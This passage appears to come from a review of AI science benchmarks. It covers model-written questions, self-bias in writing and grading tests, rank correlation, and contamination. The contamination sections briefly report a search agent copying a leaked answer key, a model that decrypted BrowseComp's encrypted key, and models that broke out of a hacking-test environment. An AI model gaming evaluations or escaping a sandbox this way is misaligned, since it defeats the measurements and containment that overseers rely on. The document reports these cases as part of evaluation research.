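Someone who writes a test question has to know the subject and foresee how a solver might misread the question and which mistakes are likely. Subject expertise doesn't guarantee that foresight. Specialists wrote all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found faults in 30 of them.

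Zheng and colleagues argue that models, too, can be good at answering questions without being good at writing them. They combined discrimination and the two kinds of fault in the table above into one score for writing, and compared it with how well the same models answered questions. The rank correlation was about 0.37. But this seems to be based on the same six models, and two unrelated rankings of six would agree at least this well about a quarter of the time, so the result can't show whether writing and answering are separate abilities. The models tested as writers were also mostly small and inexpensive, so it is little evidence about the strongest ones.

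Unlike a test question, a research question needs no answer key, but it should be worth the effort of answering. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied whether models can write such questions and recognise good ones. Their collection, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that AI models reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Each model they tested read earlier work that a paper had built on, then proposed five questions of its own.

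For 50 cases, two human experts and two model judges compared GPT-5.5's best question with the one studied in the paper and picked the less obvious one. The experts didn't know which question was GPT-5.5's.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
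| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect this when the researchers asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means more closely tied to the sources, it gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's 1.35. The model judges therefore seem able to recognise narrowness but to have overlooked it when judging novelty.

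The authors' questions had some advantages because they came from heavily cited papers and the models that reconstructed them had seen the finished work. The two experts also agreed in only 60% of cases. Still, both experts preferred the authors' questions, while both model judges preferred GPT-5.5's. A test maker who relied on model judges to choose interesting problems could therefore end up with ones that experts find obvious.

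This fits the *TheoPhysEval* organisers' impression that agents propose dull problems, though they have not tested it with a blind comparison.

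## Do the formats rank models in the same order?

A test can give misleading scores and still put models in the right order. If a new format makes every question harder, all the scores fall, but the best model usually stays ahead. The order changes only when the format lowers some models' scores more than others'. Faulty grading had this effect on PHYBench, where it put Gemini 3.1 Pro well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

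*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models answer the same questions with and without answer options:

| Model | With options | Without options | Ranks | d² |
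|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 60% | 2, 3 | 1 |
| C | 85% | 64% | 3, 2 | 1 |
| D | 79% | 52% | 4, 4 | 0 |
| E | 70% | 35% | 5, 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The average score falls by 26 points, but only B and C change places. The formula uses only ranks, so the swap would count the same whether B and C were one point apart or twenty. Two unrelated orders of five models would agree at least this well about 4% of the time.

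### A model-written copy of MMLU

In *YourBench* (2025), Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues tested whether model-written questions rank models in the same order as an established test, MMLU. They took seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and international law, and gave their system a few Wikipedia pages on each. Language models wrote new multiple-choice questions from those pages, for less than $2 per subject. Eight open-weight models then answered the original MMLU questions and the new ones.

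When scores were averaged over the seven subjects, the models ranked in the same order on both versions (ρ = 1.00), but their average score fell from 73% to 65% on the new questions. Scores fell from 83% to 48% in social science, but rose from 51% to 58% in virology and from 66% to 73% in anatomy.

The same paper reports a rank correlation of only 0.30 across all 56 pairs of model and subject, partly because the calculation mixes subjects that became harder with subjects that became easier. Within single subjects, correlations calculated from the published scores range from 0.81 to 0.98.

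Two unrelated rankings of eight models would match perfectly once in 40,320 times, so the agreement is almost certainly not luck. But the models differed so widely in ability that almost any sensible test would put the weakest and strongest in the right order. On the new questions, scores ranged from 43% for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to 73% for Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger one from 2024.

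The models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.6 points of each other on the new questions, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Another set of questions could easily reorder them, and even reversing their order would leave ρ at 0.90. The averages printed in the paper's table differ slightly from the averages of its subject scores, and using the printed ones gives a ρ of 0.93. The experiment therefore shows that model-written questions can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that they can rank leading models a few points apart.

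A matching order also doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same thing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone. It got 61% right on the YourBench copy of MMLU, compared with 39% on the original. The copy's options clearly contain more clues to the right answer, though models without this training may not use them.

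Other comparisons found less agreement. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports one comparison in which scores on human-written and model-written questions had a correlation of 0.743, and another in which the method failed. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Human-written and model-written tests ranked them differently, and on some datasets the rank correlation was negative.

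### When the writer takes its own test

*Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or grades itself. It is easy to confuse with the model's general strength or with the difficulty of the test. Suppose three models each write a test and take all three:

| Solver | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| B | 60% | 84% | 66% |
| C | 54% | 69% | 69% |

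A's test is the hardest, which hides A's advantage on it: A scores 75% there and an average of 76.5% on the other two. A fairer method is to compare A's lead over B on each of their own tests with its lead on C's test, which neither of them wrote. A beats B by 6 points on C's test and by 15 on its own, so writing the test gave A 9 extra points. On B's test, B wins by 3 points instead of losing by 6, so B's advantage is also 9 points, enough to put it ahead of the stronger model. BenchBench's table of six writers and ten solvers has the right layout for this calculation.

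One remedy is to ignore each model's score on its own test. In the example, that leaves averages of 76.5% for A, 63% for B and 61.5% for C. Each model is really 6 points better than the next, but the gaps are now 13.5 and 1.5 points because A's average leaves out the hardest test and B's leaves out the easiest.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted everyone else's. A Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, then estimated each solver's ability s and each problem's difficulty d together:

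P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

A solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty. Since the ability estimate accounts for difficulty, a model gains nothing by skipping its own hard problems. GPT-5.4 ranked first as a solver, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. However, GPT-5.4 also settled disputed answer keys, so the ranking is not fully independent of the models in it.

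### Wrong keys, familiar topics and familiar wording

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind BenchMaker, measured self-bias on questions with checkable answers. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote tests modelled on two human-made ones, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple subjects). To allow for a test's difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on the human-made test.

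The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on MMLU-Pro. If the reference models averaged 70%, a bias of 0.103 would equal about 7 points. The figure for any one model is less certain, because some models had probably seen the human-made tests in training. That would raise their scores on those tests and make their self-bias look smaller.

To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of a test at a time:

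| Possible cause | Test used to isolate it | Bias in mathematics | Bias on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human questions with the model's own keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | Human questions and keys, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys matter most because a model often repeats its own mistakes, so its wrong answers match the key. The three effects add up to more than the total bias in each column, so they must overlap. The topic figures also depend on o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators.

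SILENCER, the proposed remedy, first has the models combine their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing how other models answered. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the tests from different writers then reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests whose scores agreed with those of the whole pool reduced it to 0.014. Across all the tasks and question-writing methods tried, the average correlation with scores on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

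Pooling reduces bias mainly because each model writes a smaller share of the questions. With three writers, each model wrote a third of them, and the bias fell to about a third, from 0.100 to 0.031. But a pooled test may still favour all its writers over a model that wrote none of it, which matters when a developer compares a new model with older ones.

The way a system selects questions can also reverse the bias. AutoSciBench looks for tasks that the model writing them fails, which should put that model at a disadvantage on the finished test.

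### Writing the test and grading it

In a fully automatic test, the same model may both write the questions and grade the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two roles for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Their main task was translation between English and languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, and all three models translated them.

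For each text, the researchers ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3. They defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. An independent program graded the translations in one condition, and the model that wrote the test graded them in the other:

| Translations into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
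|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes and grades the test | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models both wrote the test and graded the translations, each one ranked itself first. Claude's translations had an average rank of 1.12 on its own test, compared with 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Most of Claude's bias came from grading, but most of GPT-4.1's remained when an independent program graded the translations.

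The writing bias seems to come from repetitive text. In the less common languages, each model repeated its own phrases, which it then translated better than its rivals did. When the researchers kept the 50 most varied of every 200 texts, the writing bias was smaller than when they kept the 50 least varied. It was −0.17 rather than −0.24 for Gemini and −0.20 rather than −0.30 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. Writing the source texts in English also brought the combined bias in translation close to zero.

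They repeated the experiment with general chatbot prompts and described self-bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba.

### Does self-bias affect science tests?

Translation has no single correct answer, so a grader has more room to favour its own work than on a science test. This bias disappears when a program compares a number with a fixed key, but it can return when a model marks derivations or applies a rubric. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four models judged their own mathematical proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the others.

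The translation study also had no answer keys, so it could not detect the largest cause of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. Their results are the better guide for science questions with checkable answers, and suggest that most of the bias would disappear if the keys came from experts, data or reliable code. The remaining effects of topic and style were about 0.02 each in mathematics, or one or two points on a typical test. Nobody has yet made these measurements on research-level physics, chemistry or biology, where a model's choice of topics might matter more.

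### Multiple choice and open answers

Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on the same science questions in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. They removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, the most-used part of GPQA, and from MMLU-Pro, and kept only the questions that still had one clear answer, 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. A language model checked the open answers against the key.

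Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% when the multiple-choice options were removed, and the order of the models changed on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, and Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The order of the open-answer scores hardly depended on which model checked the answers against the reference answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small, so current leading models might rank differently.

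A newer study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), gave six models 150 questions about the news, both with five answer options and without any. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader marked the open answers. But with only six models, fewer close pairs could change places, and news questions mostly test whether a chatbot can find a fact.

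### Final answers and steps

*PhysElite* reports final-answer scores and step scores for 18 models on the same problems. The two scores rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97, but the models' final-answer scores ranged widely, from 1.7% to 33.7%. Among five models in the middle, with final-answer scores between 17.0% and 20.0%, the correlation is −0.24. Of these five, Kimi K2 Thinking tied for the best final-answer score and had the worst step score.

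The top two models also changed places. Grok 4.2 led on final answers, with 33.7% to Claude Opus 4.6's 28.1%, but Opus led on steps, with 49.6% to 47.6%. Opus was one of the three models that graded the steps, so bias toward its own work could account for some of its two-point lead.

Dekoninck and colleagues avoided this problem by having human judges check whether each correct answer to final-answer problems from recent mathematics competitions came with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its score, while o3 lost almost 30%. A single-answer test would not have shown this large difference between the two models. The gap may be smaller in physics, because a mathematical proof has to justify every claim, while physics solvers can rely on accepted approximations.

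Smaller comparisons also show the order of models changing. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the most accurate steps despite lower final-answer accuracy. In *EngTrace*, too, different models led on final answers and on steps. The order can change even more when graders score something other than correctness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), most measures of a proof's quality, such as conciseness, had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with accuracy. Comparing FrontierScience's two tracks can't show whether format changes the order, because the tracks contain different problems.

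### An experiment that would settle it

No published study compares all three kinds of test on the same science problems with current models. Such a study could start with unpublished research results. Experts would turn each result into a single-answer question and a multi-step task, several models would write questions from the same results, and experts would check every answer key. About ten leading models would take all the versions several times. Programs, people or models outside the ranking would grade the answers.

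The study would need several hundred problems. If two models get different results on 10% of them, a three-point gap between their scores would be twice its standard error only with about 450 problems. The researchers should also split each test in half at random and compare how the halves rank the models. If rankings from two halves of the same test correlate at only ρ = 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between formats would not be evidence that the format matters.

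## Which format best withstands contamination?

No format by itself protects a test from contamination. The most important factor is when the questions, and the papers behind them, became public. The format affects how much a leak raises a score. A remembered final answer earns full marks on a single-answer question, but only some of the marks on a task that scores every step.

Contamination can raise a score by five routes:

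| Route | Example | Formats most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answer were in the training data | Websites repost a public test | Public tests of any kind, especially single-answer ones |
| The source paper or worked solution was in the training data | A new question asks for an old paper's result | Multi-step tasks from published derivations, and model-written questions from papers |
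| The model finds the answer online during the test | An agent opens a copy of the test | Public tests taken with web access, especially single-answer ones |
| The model writing the test repeats material that it and its rivals have memorised | A "new" question is a reworded textbook problem | Model-written tests |
| Developers train on the same type of question | A model practises on thousands of similar problems | Tests with a fixed style or template |

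Keeping a test private blocks only the first of these routes completely. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test whose questions come from published case reports. Even if the test never leaks, a model trained on those reports can still answer from memory.

### How much a leak can add

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is

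S = m + (1 − m)a

If a model has memorised 20% of the items and its true accuracy is 50%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Memorising a fraction m of the items raises the score of a model with true accuracy a by m(1 − a), so a leak helps weak models most. A model with a true accuracy of 90% that had memorised the same items would gain only two points instead of ten, and its lead over the first model would shrink from 40 points to 32.

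Contamination can inflate scores on derivations too. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it has memorised five of the steps, it completes the task 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The average credit per step rises much less, from 90% to 95%, so all-or-nothing scoring magnifies the effect of a leak.

The scoring rule also affects how much a model gains from memorizing only the last line of a derivation. If a derivation has ten steps and each is marked separately, the model would get one mark out of ten, but under the graph rule in PRISM-Physics it would get full marks.

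Long solutions are harder to memorise than short answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which includes worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models did little better than uncontaminated ones. At about 100 copies, their scores rose sharply to near the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

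The effect of solution length depended on how much randomness there was in the models' choice of words. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, adding randomness cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Length made almost no difference when there was no randomness and the training data contained many copies.

These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination. A strong model could use a partly memorized solution as a hint and work out the rest, but this experiment could not have detected that.

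### Answers found by web search

Test makers used to avoid contamination by writing questions after the model's training cutoff. Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that this no longer works if the model can search the web and the questions are online.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on HLE and two other tests. For about 3.4% of HLE questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent replaced its own wrong answer with the one it had found. Across the tests, blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score would change by only about half a point (0.034 × 15).

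Answers to older tests are much easier to find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Tongyi DeepResearch six medical tests. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages that revealed the answer to 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the revealed answers added about 2.5 points to its score.

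Wang and colleagues put the largest effect at about 4%, on 149 biomedical questions from HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which the search returned no suspicious web addresses, 20.8%. But their detector found revealed answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise the overall score by at most two points. Unless the detector missed several more, part of the gap probably comes from differences in question difficulty.

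A high leakage rate doesn't always have a large effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

One precaution is to limit which sites an agent can search. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to use curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. The usual version of PubMedQA gives the solver the abstract, so finding it isn't clearly cheating.

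Another precaution is to exclude pages newer than the test, but search engines do this badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked date-limited searches for questions about events that had since been decided. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Some pages had an old date but more recent text.

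Encrypting the answer key can fail too. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the key. Such cases can have little effect on the score. When Anthropic found 11 more unintended solutions in one BrowseComp run, it blocked the leaked pages and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

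Cutting off network access is the safest precaution, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment. They recommend checking the record of each run, because a test can be clean in one run and contaminated in the next.

### Secret questions and canary strings

Unpublished questions, like those in *TheoPhysEval* and First Proof, are the strongest defence against leaked questions and web search. On *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved only three more problems with web access than without. But a question stays secret only if everyone who handles it is careful. Contributors may discuss it with an AI tool, and testing a model through its developer's servers sends the question to the developer. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, as outside auditors discovered with CritPt, whose answer keys are private.

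Some test makers add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can use it to remove the files from training data, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same string in its public repository and on every item in its private set. A model that reproduces the string is therefore proof that the private set leaked only if its developers never had access to the repository, which is hard to prove. A different string for each set would give clearer evidence.

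A canary string also doesn't help if someone copies a question without it. Many test makers don't use one, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that MATH and MMLU have none. Without one, a leak can be very hard to detect. The same paper cites a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of memorisation. For text that the model had seen once or twice in training, the method scored 54.0 and 51.9, where 50 is chance.

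The paper recommends that test makers hold back a random part of every new test. If a model later scores much higher on the public part than on the held-back part, the public part has probably leaked.

### Questions from new papers

A test that starts out uncontaminated can still become easier as its answers enter the training data of newer models. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without web access, although the test is meant to measure searching.

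A model can write replacement questions cheaply from new papers. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for DBench-Bio, a biology test with new questions every month. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads an abstract from a leading journal, writes one question about its main finding, and lists the points a correct answer should make. A model then filters out unclear or trivial questions. The first two sets, from December 2025 and January 2026, have 4,231 and 3,791 questions. Agents can search PubMed, but only for papers from before the month being tested.

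All the models scored poorly, and searching the older literature did not help much. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are weak at deriving new knowledge, but many of the answers can't be derived. One question asks how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. The expected answer is a chain of events that begins when brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2. A model suggested instead that brusatol suppresses a protective pathway called NRF2, a reasonable guess that even a good biologist might have made without an experiment.

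A recent publication date also doesn't guarantee that the answer is new. Another question asks how cancer cells evade the immune system, and its answer key lists well-known mechanisms, such as producing the protein PD-L1. Biologists also often post papers online months before a journal publishes them, so a model may have seen a finding before PubMed listed it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, filtered and graded the test and also took it, which could have biased the results in its favor, although the GPT-5 models still scored highest. The first sets are about a year old, so they are no longer a clean test for current models.

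New questions can still be contaminated if their source is old. YourBench is also meant to resist contamination, but its copy of MMLU used Wikipedia pages that were probably in the models' training data. Such a test can reward models for memorising those pages, including the model that wrote the questions. Leaving that model out of the ranking would not solve the problem, because the others may have been trained on the same pages.

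### New numbers and matched problems

Procedural generation, in which a program creates new versions of a problem, makes memorised numbers useless. *EngTrace* uses it for engineering problems, and PARAMETR-Bench for longer physics tasks, such as estimating the redshifts of galaxies from images. In PARAMETR-Bench, a number called a seed determines the data, and the program fills in the marking rubric from the same values. Anyone with the seed can recreate the task, and a new seed produces a new task of similar difficulty.

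PARAMETR-Bench also includes an experiment to measure leaks. Its developer has published the data from one group of seeds, in the hope that future models will train on it, and kept a second group private. If later models do better on the public group, the data probably leaked and helped them. The experiment has no result yet and may be too small to detect anything but a large effect. Each group has 16 items, four seeds for each of four tasks. If scores typically vary by 25 points from item to item, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 9 points, and a leak would have to add about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance.

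New numbers also don't stop a model from learning the template. A developer could generate thousands of practice problems with the same program, and the model would do well on new seeds without being able to solve other kinds of problem. The best check is to include types of problem the developers haven't seen.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, changed the subject of a problem but kept its structure. Their test, IsoSci, has 144 pairs of problems. In one pair, the physics problem asks for the pressure of a gas:

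P = nRT/V = (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300)/49.2 ≈ 1.0 atm

The matching chemistry problem asks for the acidity of a weak acid:

pH = −log √(K_a C) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.10) ≈ 2.9

Both problems require the solver to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate. A solver who can do only one of them probably doesn't know the formula for the other.

The researchers used the pairs in five comparisons between a standard model and a version that reasons at length before answering. Reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one in 69 pairs, but in 63 of them (91%) it helped with only one of the two problems. The researchers conclude that most of the gains came from recalling knowledge rather than from better reasoning.

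However, chance could produce much the same result. Of about 1,440 answers, 75 improved, or roughly one in 20, and these fell in the 69 pairs. If improvements this rare were scattered at random, both problems would improve in only about two pairs, and 97% of the pairs with any improvement would have just one improved answer. The researchers acknowledge that their percentage is an upper limit on the role of knowledge.

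IsoSci can't cleanly detect contamination either. Most of the original problems came from public tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their partner problems. A model that solves only the original may have memorised it, or may not know the science needed for the partner. Isolating memorisation requires a partner that tests the same knowledge with different wording and numbers, as in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues.

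### Questions with no known answer

If nobody knows the answer to a question, no answer key can leak. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each was at least two years old and had attracted interest but no answers. Models and people also checked that the questions were clear and difficult.

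The problem is how to mark the responses. Nie and colleagues use models to screen out wrong ones, then ask people to check the rest. The best model in 2025 passed the screening on 15% of the questions, but experts have confirmed only some of those answers, so the 15% is not an accuracy score. The researchers also admit that someone may have answered a question elsewhere, so a model could still have memorised the solution.

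Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *OpenProblemBench* from 82 unsolved problems in the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, and searched for existing solutions. Seven models attempted every problem without web access, and four models judged the results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% of problems judged solved.

The judges agreed that Astra was the best, but disagreed on how many problems it had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer as Astra, accepted 15 of Astra's solutions, while GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max accepted nine each. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.8-Max was judged to have solved five problems both with and without web access, but the number on which it made substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68 with access.

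Tests built on open problems reduce contamination but make grading less certain, unless a program can check the solution, as in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An open problem stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution, so the list of problems needs regular updates.

### When is knowing the literature cheating?

Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. Counting all prior knowledge would be odd, since scientists are supposed to know the literature. Remembering a reaction from a textbook is part of the ability being measured in a test of chemistry knowledge, but it makes the score misleading if the test is meant to measure the ability to work out new reactions.

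For tests of research ability, it helps to ask whether someone working on an unsolved problem would have access to the same information. They would have published methods and related results, but not an answer key. On *TheoPhysEval*'s black hole problem, finding and adapting the published calculation is normal research, unlike downloading HLE's answers from Hugging Face.

First Proof's √3 problem falls in between. The proofs that followed its author's published paper are good evidence that the systems could find or recall a relevant argument and apply it, but weak evidence that they could have invented it.

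Test makers can also supply the literature. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) takes questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025 and gives each one a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average. The documents contain the ideas needed to solve the problem and some irrelevant material, but not the answer. A question counted as depending on those ideas only if a model failed it three times without help, then solved it at least once in three attempts when given the ideas. Newer models may have been trained on the source papers, so these checks need repeating.

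Each model answers under four conditions: with no help, with a list of the necessary ideas, with only the relevant documents, and with all the documents. The differences in its results show whether it lacks the knowledge, can't find it in the documents, or can't use it. Some models did worse with all the documents than with none.
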